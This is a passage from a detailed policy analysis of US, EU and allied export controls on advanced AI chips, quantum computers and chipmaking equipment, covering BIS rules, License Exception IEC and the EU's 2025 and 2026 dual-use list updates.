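A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the 2025 framework and added new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement from the agency that normally writes such rules. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The main requirements are now these:

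- **Thresholds.** The TPP and density limits from 2023 still define which chips fall under 3A090, and 4A090 still covers the computers that contain them.
- **Countries.** The license requirement for the 2023 country groups is back in place of the worldwide one. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.
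- **Sales to China.** BIS reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. It does not allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.
- **Remote access.** Exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content.
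- **Model weights.** Entry 4E091 no longer exists, so the CCL has no separate entry for model weights.
- **Foreign-made chips.** The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing still applies worldwide. It is one of the few parts of the 2025 framework that BIS kept.

Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP in the table above gives almost the same number. A data center already above that level has 90 days to obtain a license or may lose access to future exports.

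### What one government can do with its own entry

No multilateral regime controls the H200, but the United States could have approved the same sales to China even if 3A090 had been a Wassenaar item. Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions and stricter national controls to each member, so the United States could also have tightened the entry.

The difference between multilateral and unilateral entries is how freely the United States can loosen them. If the 3A090 thresholds came from Wassenaar, the United States could not raise them or delete the entry without going back on a commitment to 41 other states, unless they all agreed. Entry 4E091 involved no such commitment. BIS created it, stopped enforcing it and deleted it within two years, and no other government could object that the United States had broken a promise.

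The United States can also bargain with an entry more easily when it has made no commitment to other governments. Under a multilateral control, every member restricts its own companies. If one member sells exceptions for a share of the revenue, it benefits from the others' restraint, and they have reason to complain or to approve similar sales themselves. No other government had restricted its companies in exchange for 3A090 when BIS wrote it, although the European Union has since added very powerful chips to its own list. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article from December 2026, describes export control under President Trump as an "executive bargaining chip". The H200 terms and the investment conditions for the Gulf states support that description.

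Domestic law is the remaining constraint. The tariff route for the H200 suggests that the administration takes some legal limits seriously, but the remote access rule may test others. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which implies that BIS thought it needed one. Congress could limit the executive further. Eastland reported on December 4 that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach chip export bills to the annual defense legislation.

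The advantage of acting alone is speed. BIS put 3A090 into effect two weeks after announcing it. About a year later, it closed the gap that had allowed exports of the A800. The H200 policy became a published rule just over five weeks after it was announced. By contrast, Wassenaar's uncontroversial increase in the general computer threshold took some 15 months to enter US law after the members agreed to it. Because manufacturers replace AI chips every year or two, controls adopted that slowly would often apply to the previous generation.

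That speed leaves partners uncertain about the rules. Until 2025, a data center in Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a US license unless it belonged to a company from an embargoed country. The January 2025 framework would have imposed a license requirement and a quantity limit from May. The United States dropped both two days before they were due to apply, considered a system based on order size in early 2026, and brought back a license requirement that November. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary can now designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so a country that is not on the list today has little assurance that it will stay off next year.

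A multilateral regime might not have protected Malaysia or the other four countries added with it, since none of them is a Wassenaar member. Much of the instability also came from a change of president and disagreements within the administration. But a partner cannot easily separate these causes from the effects of unilateral control, because when an entry depends on one government's policy, a change in that policy directly affects every buyer.

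The November rule can affect even countries that Washington does not suspect of diverting chips. It requires chip factories to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Companies can qualify if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of partner countries, neither of which includes Israel. Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers without prior approval to face disruption immediately, because the rule took effect on the day BIS published it and BIS will read the comments afterwards.

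## Matching national lists and the US license exception that rewards them

Wassenaar members have not agreed to control quantum computers, but any government can list them under its own law. Spain did so in May 2023, and ten more US partners had similar controls by November 2024. The United States issued its own controls on September 6, 2024, in a rule that requires a license for every destination but waives it for countries with equivalent controls. The United States had acted alone on AI chips, but several partners controlled quantum computers before it did.

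### How governments list items without Wassenaar

EU member states share a common dual-use list, but Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation lets each state add items for reasons of public security or human rights. Spain used this power in the ministerial order *Orden ICT/534/2023, de 26 de mayo* (BOE, 2023), which created entry 4A901 for quantum computers. According to the order, the European Commission and the Council of the EU had identified the item as important for nonproliferation, although no regime controlled it.

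The entry depends on two measurements. One is the number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer before any error correction. The other is the error rate of the C-NOT gate, an operation in which one qubit determines whether another flips. The Spanish limits are as follows:

| Working physical qubits | Highest C-NOT error rate that the entry covers |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
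| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any rate |

The entry covers a 150-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.1 percent but not the same machine at 0.2 percent. The limits loosen as machines grow because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, larger systems can tolerate more errors and still correct them. A small machine with excellent qubits may also be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits.

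The US entry, 4A906, uses the same two measurements and also starts at 34 qubits. Two governments are unlikely to have chosen that number independently, so they probably worked from a common draft. The most likely source is the quantum text that Wassenaar members were already discussing in 2022.

The next table lists the main adopters. Most of the dates come from *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and some may be dates of announcement. The British date comes from *NTE 2024/04* (2024), a notice from the UK's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU). The other columns are based on the November 1, 2024 version of *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), the table in which BIS recognizes foreign controls. "Yes" means that BIS accepted the country's control as equivalent to its own.

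| Country | National control | Quantum computers | Cryogenic chips | Gate-all-around technology | Metal 3D printers | Rows, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | May 2023; more in August 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 9 |
| France | February 2, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 12 |
| United Kingdom | April 1, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |
| Canada | June 19, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 12 |
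| Italy | July 1, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |
| Australia | August 14, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 13 |
| Germany | By September 6, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 15 |
| Japan | September 8, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 14 |
| Finland | September 15, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |
| Denmark | By September 17, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 13 |
| Norway | October 3, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |

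Some governments went further than the US rule. Hogan Lovells' *New export controls* describes three British entries, one of which covers computers that contain certain integrated circuits. So the United Kingdom had listed some advanced computing hardware, the category covered by the unilateral US entries 3A090 and 4A090, well before the EU did.

CSIS collects the reasons governments gave. The United Kingdom wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", and Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway argued that a control works only if as many countries as possible adopt it, because buyers can otherwise get around it. South Korea moved later, and in December 2024 Asia Business Daily reported that the country planned to list 21 items, including quantum computers and 3D printing, in the first half of 2025.

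### What the US rule of September 2024 controls

The September rule added 18 ECCNs and revised nine. Besides the computers themselves, the eleven quantum entries cover equipment and materials that their makers need:

- **3A901** covers chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin (about −269 °C) or below, and amplifiers that read the weak signals from qubits.
- **3A904** covers refrigeration systems that provide at least 600 milliwatts of cooling power at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours, along with certain components.
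- **3B904** covers equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures.
- **3C907, 3C908 and 3C909** cover silicon and germanium materials enriched in isotopes that have no nuclear spin, which suit one type of qubit.

The cryogenic chips in 3A901 would solve a wiring problem in quantum computers. Superconducting quantum processors run at about 0.02 kelvin, while ordinary chips generally stop working below −40 °C. Engineers therefore keep the control chips away from the coldest part of the machine and connect them by cable, and the amount of cabling makes it hard to add qubits. A control chip that worked at 4 kelvin could sit inside the refrigerator.

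Entry 3E905 covers know-how for developing and making chips with gate-all-around transistors. Unlike Wassenaar's 2021 control on design software, it covers manufacturing, including "process recipes", the settings for each step. It leaves out chip layouts, design tools and the vertical transistors in 3D flash memory.

Two more entries, meant to prevent reverse engineering, cover electron microscopes for imaging chips (3B903) and software that can reconstruct a chip's layout from the images (3D907). The remaining four cover metal 3D printers, the related software and know-how, and technology for coating the ceramic composites in jet engines. BIS also tightened some paragraphs of 3B001, which covers chipmaking equipment.

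Exporters need a license to send these items to any country. BIS presumes approval for Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of Wassenaar members. It presumes denial for countries that raise national security concerns or are under US arms embargoes, including China. It reviews applications for all other destinations case by case.

The rule gives two main reasons for control, national security and regional stability. BIS explained that it does not usually combine them for items related to conventional weapons, because a regime has unanimously agreed to those controls. No regime had adopted the controls in this rule, so BIS added regional stability and called that part of the control unilateral. It also said that the controls were consistent with those of several partners and that the United States would still propose the items to the relevant regime, as section 1758 requires.

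BIS put the rule into effect at once and took comments until November 5, 2024. BIS's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) then changed the version date and web address of the country table. It is unclear whether BIS has issued a final version of the September rule.

### How a country qualifies for License Exception IEC

IEC stands for Implemented Export Controls. A country qualifies for one item at a time, by controlling that item with technical parameters that "substantially align" with the American ones. BIS judges whether they do, and the section on the exception gives no procedure for foreign governments to apply. When a country qualifies, BIS adds it to the item's row in the table, with the date from which exporters can use the exception.

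A country can qualify for only some of the items in a row. France is listed under 3A901 "for 3A901.a only", so it qualifies for cryogenic chips but not for the amplifiers in the same entry. In November 2024, eleven countries qualified for at least some items, but only Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland and Norway qualified for all 24 rows.

The exception also covers shipments between listed countries. A British company can send an American refrigeration system to Italy without a US license, though British export law still applies. License Exception IEC does not cover 3A090, the US entry on AI chips, so a country gains nothing under the exception by copying that entry.

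The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the table on its website, but the regulation incorporates a specific dated version. In December 2025 the regulation still cited the version of September 17, 2024, which added Denmark, Finland and Japan. Norway joined later, on November 1. Incorporation by reference normally covers only the cited version, so Norway's eligibility had a weaker legal basis than the website suggests. BIS had promised to update the online table as more countries acted, and it probably regards Norway as eligible. It is unclear whether any country has joined since.

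### Shipping a quantum computer to Japan or South Korea

Suppose an American company has built a quantum computer that falls under 4A906 and has buyers in Japan and South Korea. The worldwide requirement applies to both sales. For the Japanese sale, the company would proceed as follows:

1. It finds the row for 4A906 in the table. Japan has been there since September 17, 2024, with no limits.
2. It checks that none of the EAR's restrictions on particular buyers and uses applies, because the exception does not remove them.
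3. It ships the machine without a license and reports the export to the government under code C70. The notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C70* introduced this code for the exception.

South Korea is not in the November 2024 table, so the company would have to apply for a license for that sale. BIS would presume approval because South Korea is in Country Group A:1, but the company would have to wait for a decision and might receive a license with conditions. BIS would presume denial of an application to sell the same machine to China.

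The Japanese buyer could later send the computer to Germany under the same exception. Sending it to South Korea would require a US license.

A sale to Spain shows why the company must check every item in an order. Spain is in the row for quantum computers but not in the row for 4D906, which covers software for developing their qubit devices and control components. The company could send the computer to Spain without a license but would need one for that software.

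The example also suggests that the exception is a modest reward. Asia Business Daily reported concern that Korean companies would be at a disadvantage, but also an assessment that the effect would be small because the United States planned to approve their applications. Seven of the eleven countries already had their controls in place when the rule took effect, and they qualified that day. The exception could have influenced them only if the United States had promised it in advance, which is possible, since BIS describes extensive earlier talks with partners.

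### Gaps and differences between the lists

"Substantially align" allows for different thresholds. A partner whose limit is slightly higher than the American one may still qualify for the exception, even though its companies can export machines that their US competitors cannot. BIS addresses this with partial eligibility, as with France and the amplifiers, but the table applies it inconsistently. France qualifies without limits for 3E901, which includes know-how for cryogenic refrigeration systems, although BIS does not recognize a French control on the systems themselves. In the row on software for developing chipmaking equipment, a note limits Japan's eligibility to cryogenic chips and electron microscopes, which that row does not cover. These look like drafting errors, but exporters have to guess what BIS meant.

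Adoption is also uneven. All eleven countries control quantum computers and gate-all-around technology, but in November 2024 only four had a recognized control on metal 3D printers or isotopically enriched silicon. The Netherlands did not appear in any row, even though it had national controls on chipmaking tools.

Uneven adoption creates a loophole inside the EU because goods move freely between member states. Trade commissioner Dombrovskis explained in 2024 that a company could transfer an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, then export it from there. The EU responded in November 2025 by adding to its common list items on which the regimes could not agree unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. This should help the remaining member states qualify for the US exception, if BIS updates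 its table.

Several countries have kept changing their lists since 2024:

- Japan's cabinet decided in March 2025 to add metal 3D printers, cryogenic refrigeration equipment, silicon and germanium materials and ceramic coating technology, as the trade ministry announced in METI's *「外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025). Further changes for critical and emerging technologies took effect in February 2026, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025).
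- Spain issued new orders in May 2025 and May 2026. BOE (2025) argues that Spain needs national controls beyond the EU's rules so that it can react quickly to security threats, and BOE (2026) again relies on Article 9.
- The United Kingdom replaced its three national entries in December 2025. ECJU's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that the new ones match the EU's list, which applies directly in Northern Ireland. The EU changes had taken effect there a month earlier than in Great Britain.

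Each change can be sensible on its own, but the governments have no common procedure, like Wassenaar's annual revision, to keep their lists aligned. If the 34-qubit threshold becomes outdated, every government will have to revise its own entry, and some may choose a different number. The codes have already diverged. For quantum computers, the United States uses 4A906, Spain's 2023 order used 4A901, and the United Kingdom moved from PL9014 to 4A506.

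### Costs for exporters

BIS expected the September rule to generate about 800 additional filings. The new entries are stricter in some ways than entries that implement regime decisions, because they require a license for every country and allow fewer exceptions. Besides IEC, exporters can use only parts of four other license exceptions, which cover purposes such as temporary exports, replacement parts and government use. IEC's country list for cryogenic refrigeration systems does not include Canada, for example, so an American company may need a license to ship one to Toronto.

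BIS softened the effect with the presumption of approval for Country Group A:1. It also gave exporters 60 days to comply for quantum items going to those countries, and invited comments on how the exception would affect supply chains.

European companies face the same problem. CSIS reports that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU worried about smaller firms dealing with conflicting national rules. The Confederation of Finnish Industries blamed the difficulty of adding items at Wassenaar for a rise in uncoordinated national controls. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, objected more to the differences between national controls than to the controls themselves. It wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them.

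Neither South Korea nor Taiwan was in the table, which was a particular problem for their companies that use gate-all-around technology. BIS gave them a separate general license, which lets American suppliers continue sharing this technology for development or production that had begun by September 6, 2024. Exporters must report these transfers every year. The license excludes work directed by companies with headquarters in China or other countries of concern.

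### Rules for foreign employees

For most of the new items, BIS limited the license requirement for deemed exports, meaning access by foreign employees, to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country of concern. An engineer who was born in China but has since become a Canadian citizen would not need a license. The treatment of people who do fall under the requirement depends on the technology:

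| Technology | Employees from countries of concern |
|---|---|
| Quantum computing | General license for current and new employees, with annual reports |
| Gate-all-around transistors | General license for those employed by September 6, 2024, with annual reports; new hires need a license |
| Metal 3D printing | Those employed by September 6, 2024, are exempt; new hires need a license |
| Dry etching equipment for chipmaking | No license or report |

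BIS made the broadest concession for quantum computing because the field depends on foreign researchers. It wrote that temporary residents earn more than half of the related US degrees, and that requiring licenses would be "devastating to the continued progress" of the field. Instead of getting licenses, employers must report the people who receive the technology and tell BIS within 30 days when one of them leaves.

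A Chinese citizen can therefore learn how to build a machine at an American company that could not ship the same machine to China. The reports show BIS who has access, and it can impose a license requirement on an individual, but by then the person may already have learned the technology. BIS asked companies how many employees a stricter rule would affect and whether it would lead them to move research abroad. For metal 3D printing, it applied the license requirement because it had no comparable information about the workforce.

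## How the European Union listed items that Wassenaar did not adopt

EU member states had different national controls on quantum computers, which left a loophole that a common entry on the EU's dual-use list would close. The list, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, applies in all 27 member states. The European Commission updates it, but may not add an item just because it considers it dangerous. In 2025 the Commission began to rely on member states' declarations for items on which Wassenaar had made no decision. The EU now controls quantum computers, advanced AI chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment that are not on Wassenaar's list.

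### The limit on the Commission's power

Article 17(1) of the regulation lets the Commission amend the list through delegated acts, rules it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. Helder quotes the condition that amendments must conform to the "obligations and commitments" that member states, and in some cases the EU itself, have accepted "as members of" the regimes or by ratifying treaties. In practice, the Commission waited for the regimes to change their lists and copied the changes about once a year.

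The EU is a member of the Australia Group and an observer at the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it is not itself a member of Wassenaar. When Russia blocked a Wassenaar control, the Commission had no Wassenaar entry to copy into the EU list, even if every EU government wanted the control.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) describes two ways to act without the regimes, neither of which suited quantum computers or chips. Article 5 allows EU-wide controls on cyber-surveillance items only, and nobody had yet used it. Articles 9 and 10 let one member state require licenses for items on another's national list, once the Commission has published those lists in a compilation. The first compilation appeared in October 2023. The Commission doubted that this would produce uniform controls, since each government can ignore the others' entries.

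### Declarations in place of a regime decision

According to the National Law Review (2026), the White Paper proposed a third way, in which the Commission would add the blocked items by delegated act after the member states confirmed that they accepted corresponding international commitments. A public consultation in early 2024 drew only 23 replies.

The first use of the procedure took less than six months:

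1. On May 23, 2025, the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items.
2. On June 5 the Commission sent the relevant documents to the Parliament and the Council, and a week later it consulted the member states' experts.
3. On September 8 it adopted the new list.
4. The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, which either could have extended by another two.
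5. The list appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 14 and took effect the next day.

Only 13 days passed between the first two steps, so officials had probably settled the technical text before the governments made their declaration.

The legal argument depends on how one reads "as members of". A recital in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". On this reading, Article 17 requires a commitment that states have accepted as Wassenaar members, whether or not Wassenaar as a body adopted the control. In the memorandum attached to the adopted text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the Commission openly states that its power extends to commitments that Wassenaar has "not yet" added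 to its own list.

### The 500 series

The EU gave the new items their own numbers, from 500 to 599 within each product group, so a reader can tell them apart from items that a regime adopted. This is clearer than the American list, where entry 3B001 mixes the two. The EU kept Wassenaar's text on chipmaking equipment in 3B001 and put its own additions in 3B501.

The numbers also contain a clue to where the text came from. The EU's 3A001.a, which copies Wassenaar's list of controlled chips, ends at paragraph 14, and the EU-only entry 3A501.a starts at paragraph 15. In the same way, 3B001 ends at paragraph j, and the wholly new paragraphs of 3B501 run from k to n. The drafters seem to have numbered the items as if Wassenaar had already adopted them, which would be natural if they were working from Wassenaar proposals. The plurilateral entries that the United States created in 2024 fit the same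 pattern, as their last two digits show:

| Item | US entry | EU entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic chips | 3A901 | 3A501.a.15 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 3A904 | 3A504 |
| Electron microscopes for imaging chips | 3B903 | 3B503 |
| Cryogenic wafer testing equipment | 3B904 | 3B504 |
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 |
| AI chips | 3A090 | 3A501.a.16 |

AI chips are the exception, because the United States had listed them two years earlier under its own control number. Their place in the EU's numbering sequence suggests that someone had also drafted a Wassenaar item for them, which would fit reports that Russia blocked controls on advanced computing circuits.

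The other 2025 entries include metal 3D printers, high-temperature coatings and boards with large programmable logic chips. The 2025 update also contained ordinary regime decisions, such as the Australia Group's control on peptide synthesizers, and these kept the usual numbering.

The member states made a second declaration on April 15, 2026. The Commission adopted the resulting list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, on September 14, and it took effect on November 20. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters, places most of the new semiconductor items in the existing entries 3A501 and 3B501. The additions to 3B501 include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and cleaning single wafers.

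The second update went well beyond semiconductors. The National Law Review counts seven further EU-only items, among them:

- equipment for making silicon carbide fibers
- 3D printers for explosives and propellants
- know-how for the compressors in gas turbines
- small, high-resolution rotary encoders, which measure the angle of a shaft
- power semiconductors that can block more than 5,000 volts

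The EU also loosened one of its own controls. Quantum computers stay on the list, but the general entry on computer technology no longer covers know-how for developing, producing or using them. Know-how for developing or producing their main parts, such as qubit devices, remains controlled.

Some countries outside the EU copy its list. Norway reproduces it as List II of its own export control regulation, and Mondaq (2026) expected Norway to update List II after the EU update. The United Kingdom had already matched its entries to the first 500 series in December 2025. Within the EU, some member states still keep national lists alongside the common one. In July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation of these national lists, with contributions from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

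### Which chips the EU and the United States control

The EU's 2025 entry covers chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. The formula for TPP is the American one, but the threshold is a quarter higher than the US figure of 4,800, and the entry had no test for performance density, meaning TPP per square millimeter of chip. The 2026 update added chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their density is at least 5.92 and they are designed for data centers. Applied to the three Nvidia chips discussed earlier, the rules give these results:

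| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| US entry 3A090 since 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU list of November 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| EU list of November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first list therefore did not cover the A100 or the A800, which have the same processing power, but the second does. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so the EU has covered it since 2025. Neither list covers the H20, whose TPP is above 1,600 but whose density of 2.9 is too low for the rules that start at that level.

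The A100 only just qualifies. If Nvidia had spread the same processing power over 844 square millimeters instead of 826, the density would have fallen below 5.92 and the EU entry would not apply. The US entry still would, because it covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more regardless of density. There are other differences too:

- The United States has a second tier, 3A090.b, for less dense chips. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters has a density of 5, which falls within that tier but outside the EU list.
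- A gaming chip with a TPP of 5,000 falls under the US entry. It does not fall under the EU one, which exempts chips for other uses until they reach 6,000.
- The United States also lists high-bandwidth memory. Neither EU update appears to include it.

The EU list applies to more destinations than the US one. Exporters need some form of authorization to send a listed chip anywhere outside the EU, while the US requirement for 3A090 applies to particular groups of countries and to companies headquartered in some of them.

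The EU text also appears to contain a mistake. It gives two examples of chips that meet the threshold of 6,000. The first performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 750 × 8 is 6,000. The second performs 300 trillion at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the US threshold. The most likely explanation is that the drafters started from the US text and updated only one example. The EU later issued a *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, but it is unclear whether this fixed the example.

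### Who decides on a sale

Even after the EU lists a chip, each member state decides whether to authorize or block exports of it from its territory, according to a European Commission factsheet on the White Paper. A German company that wants to ship an H100 to India, for example, applies to the German authorities.

The general authorization EU001 lets exporters ship to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (including Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States without applying for a license, as long as they meet its conditions. It excludes some sensitive items, but the 500-series entries do not appear to be among them. Under the American exception for countries with equivalent controls, by contrast, countries qualify item by item. New Zealand was not in the American table of eligible countries in November 2024, but a Finnish company can send a quantum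 computer there under EU001 regardless of what New Zealand's own list contains. EU001 does not cover South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, so sales to them need another authorization.

China is also outside it. Annex I contains no presumption of approval or denial for any country, whereas BIS writes such presumptions into its rules. An EU member state could approve an H200 sale to China that BIS would refuse, or refuse one that BIS would approve. A European exporter may also need a US license if the chip falls under the foreign direct product rule.

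The available licensing figures are for 2024, before the 500 series existed. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the value of authorized dual-use trade that year at €77.6 billion. China was the largest destination for individual and general authorizations, with 25 percent of their value, or roughly €8.5 billion. Member states reported 487 denials across all destinations, worth €0.2 billion. The report does not break down by destination the "global" authorizations, which cover many shipments by one exporter and made up almost half of all authorized trade. Member states have licensed a large trade in listed goods with China, so the new entries should not be read as a ban, although the 2024 figures cannot show how governments will treat AI chips.

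A listing does prohibit sales to Russia, with limited exceptions, because the EU's sanctions regulation bans the sale of dual-use goods there and defines those goods by reference to Annex I. The ban therefore covers each item on the day the Commission adds it. Russia could once delay this by blocking a control at Wassenaar, but the declarations mean that it can no longer do so for goods from EU suppliers.

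American and EU policy diverged further on November 19, 2026, when the EU published its second list and BIS issued its rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the computing limit applies to "linked data centers" as a group, so a cloud company cannot avoid it by dividing its capacity among several sites. The EU's chip entries cover hardware exports. A data center in France could rent out its H100s to a Chinese company without exporting a chip, but under the US rule its supplier might need a license to send the data center more chips.

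### Doubts about the procedure

Published criticism has mostly concerned the balance of power in the EU, not the validity of the regulations. According to WorldECR, a European Parliament research briefing reports that many experts saw the 2025 update as a sign that the EU was "consolidating powers in export controls". Some legal experts saw it as a step towards using export controls for economic security in general. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* calls the update a break with the existing system. It cites the Financial Times, which reported that the Commission had not acted without international consensus at any time since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Commission replied that uniform controls are more effective and transparent and treat companies equally.

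The first of these criticisms is somewhat overstated. The Commission cannot add an item unless all the member states have accepted a commitment to control it, and the member states still issue the licenses. Under this procedure, each of the 27 EU governments has a veto, instead of each of the 42 Wassenaar members. The Court of Justice also held in 1995, in two cases that the White Paper cites, that restrictions on dual-use exports are part of the EU's common trade policy even when they serve security aims. Those rulings answer the objection that such controls are purely a national matter, but they do not settle whether Article 17 lets the Commission impose them by delegated act.

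Article 17 was written for commitments that states accept as regime members, and one could argue that a promise among EU governments is not such a commitment if the regime has rejected it. If any joint declaration is enough, the condition hardly limits what EU governments can agree to list. Cyprus is a further complication because it does not belong to Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" in the recital may be there to allow for this. But Cyprus has always had to apply Wassenaar items through Annex I, and nobody seems to have considered that a problem.

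The declarations are also hard for outsiders to check. The 2025 recital cites no published text, so a company cannot compare what the governments accepted with what the Commission listed. The Commission also has not shown that Russia blocked each item. For the rotary encoders and power semiconductors of 2026, the public record is little more than the statement, relayed by The Brussels Times, that member states had accepted the additional commitments within Wassenaar. The procedure began as a response to Russia's veto, but its legal basis does not require a veto, so the EU could use it for items that Wassenaar has never seriously discussed.

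The Parliament and the Council have had several chances to object. Both updates passed their scrutiny period. The Commission's authority to issue delegated acts also came up for renewal, since the regulation granted it for five years from September 9, 2021. In a *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on those powers, dated July 24 but due by December 2025, the Commission cited the member states' extra commitments as one of its grounds for updating the list and asked for a tacit extension of five years. The second update depends on that extension, because the Commission adopted it on September 14, 2026, just after the first five years had ended. The update's publication in November suggests that neither institution regarded this as an obstacle. It is unclear whether any company has challenged either update in court.

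### Whether the EU followed Washington

The EU took much of its technical text on AI chips from the United States. It adopted the American measure of computing power, apparently kept an American example by accident, and in 2026 chose the same two figures, 1,600 and 5.92, that BIS had used since 2023. The American controls also came first. The EU's first chip entry came about three years after 3A090, and its density test took effect three years and three days after the American one. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*, observes that the 2025 update brought the EU closer to the United States, which had already introduced many of the same controls.

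The EU's 2025 regulation and its memorandum cite the member states' commitments, Russia's conduct in the regimes and the need for the same controls in all 27 countries. They do not mention American policy. The need for common controls was real, because seven member states had adopted national lists for emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Spain controlled quantum computers more than a year before the United States did, so in that field the EU was following its own members.

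The White Paper treats the American chip controls of 2022 as a problem. It groups them with Japanese and Chinese measures as examples of unilateral controls, and warns that unilateral controls with effects abroad can prevent EU companies from exporting their products. The Commission also worried that the lack of a common EU position exposed individual member states to geopolitical pressure. The Parliament's briefing gives the example of the Dutch company ASML. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older generations of ASML's lithography machines, and calls for an EU-level approach increased. A common list could help the Netherlands resist such pressure, but it could also make it easier for Washington to obtain the same control from 27 countries at once.

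These documents support the conclusion that the EU built the procedure for its own reasons and then filled part of the list with American specifications. They give less evidence of why it included AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, so the EU had less need to restrict its own manufacturers than it had with quantum computers or chipmaking tools. The United States may have asked for the entry. The two sides had discussed export controls in their Trade and Technology Council, and in April 2024 they agreed to align their priorities further, though the Commission's account of that meeting concerns controls on Russia and does not mention AI chips. If the United States did ask, the EU did not adopt the American threshold at first, and for a year it left the A100 off its list, although BIS had written its original limits around that chip.

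## Chipmaking equipment: agreements with allies and US rules for foreign-made tools

The United States could restrict exports of AI chips made in Taiwan without another government's help, but it has less leverage over the tools used to make them. A chip factory needs machines that deposit thin layers of material on silicon wafers, print patterns on the wafers, etch away parts of the layers and measure the results. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell many of these machines, but Tokyo Electron in Japan sells competing ones. The most advanced printing machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and no American company makes anything comparable.

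A CCL entry does not by itself cover a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands and ships to China. If BIS stops Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron may take the order. For advanced lithography machines, there is no American seller to restrict. The United States has therefore tried to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls, and has also claimed legal authority over foreign-made machines. In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring the use of that authority wherever efforts to persuade allies fell short.

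### The Dutch and Japanese lists

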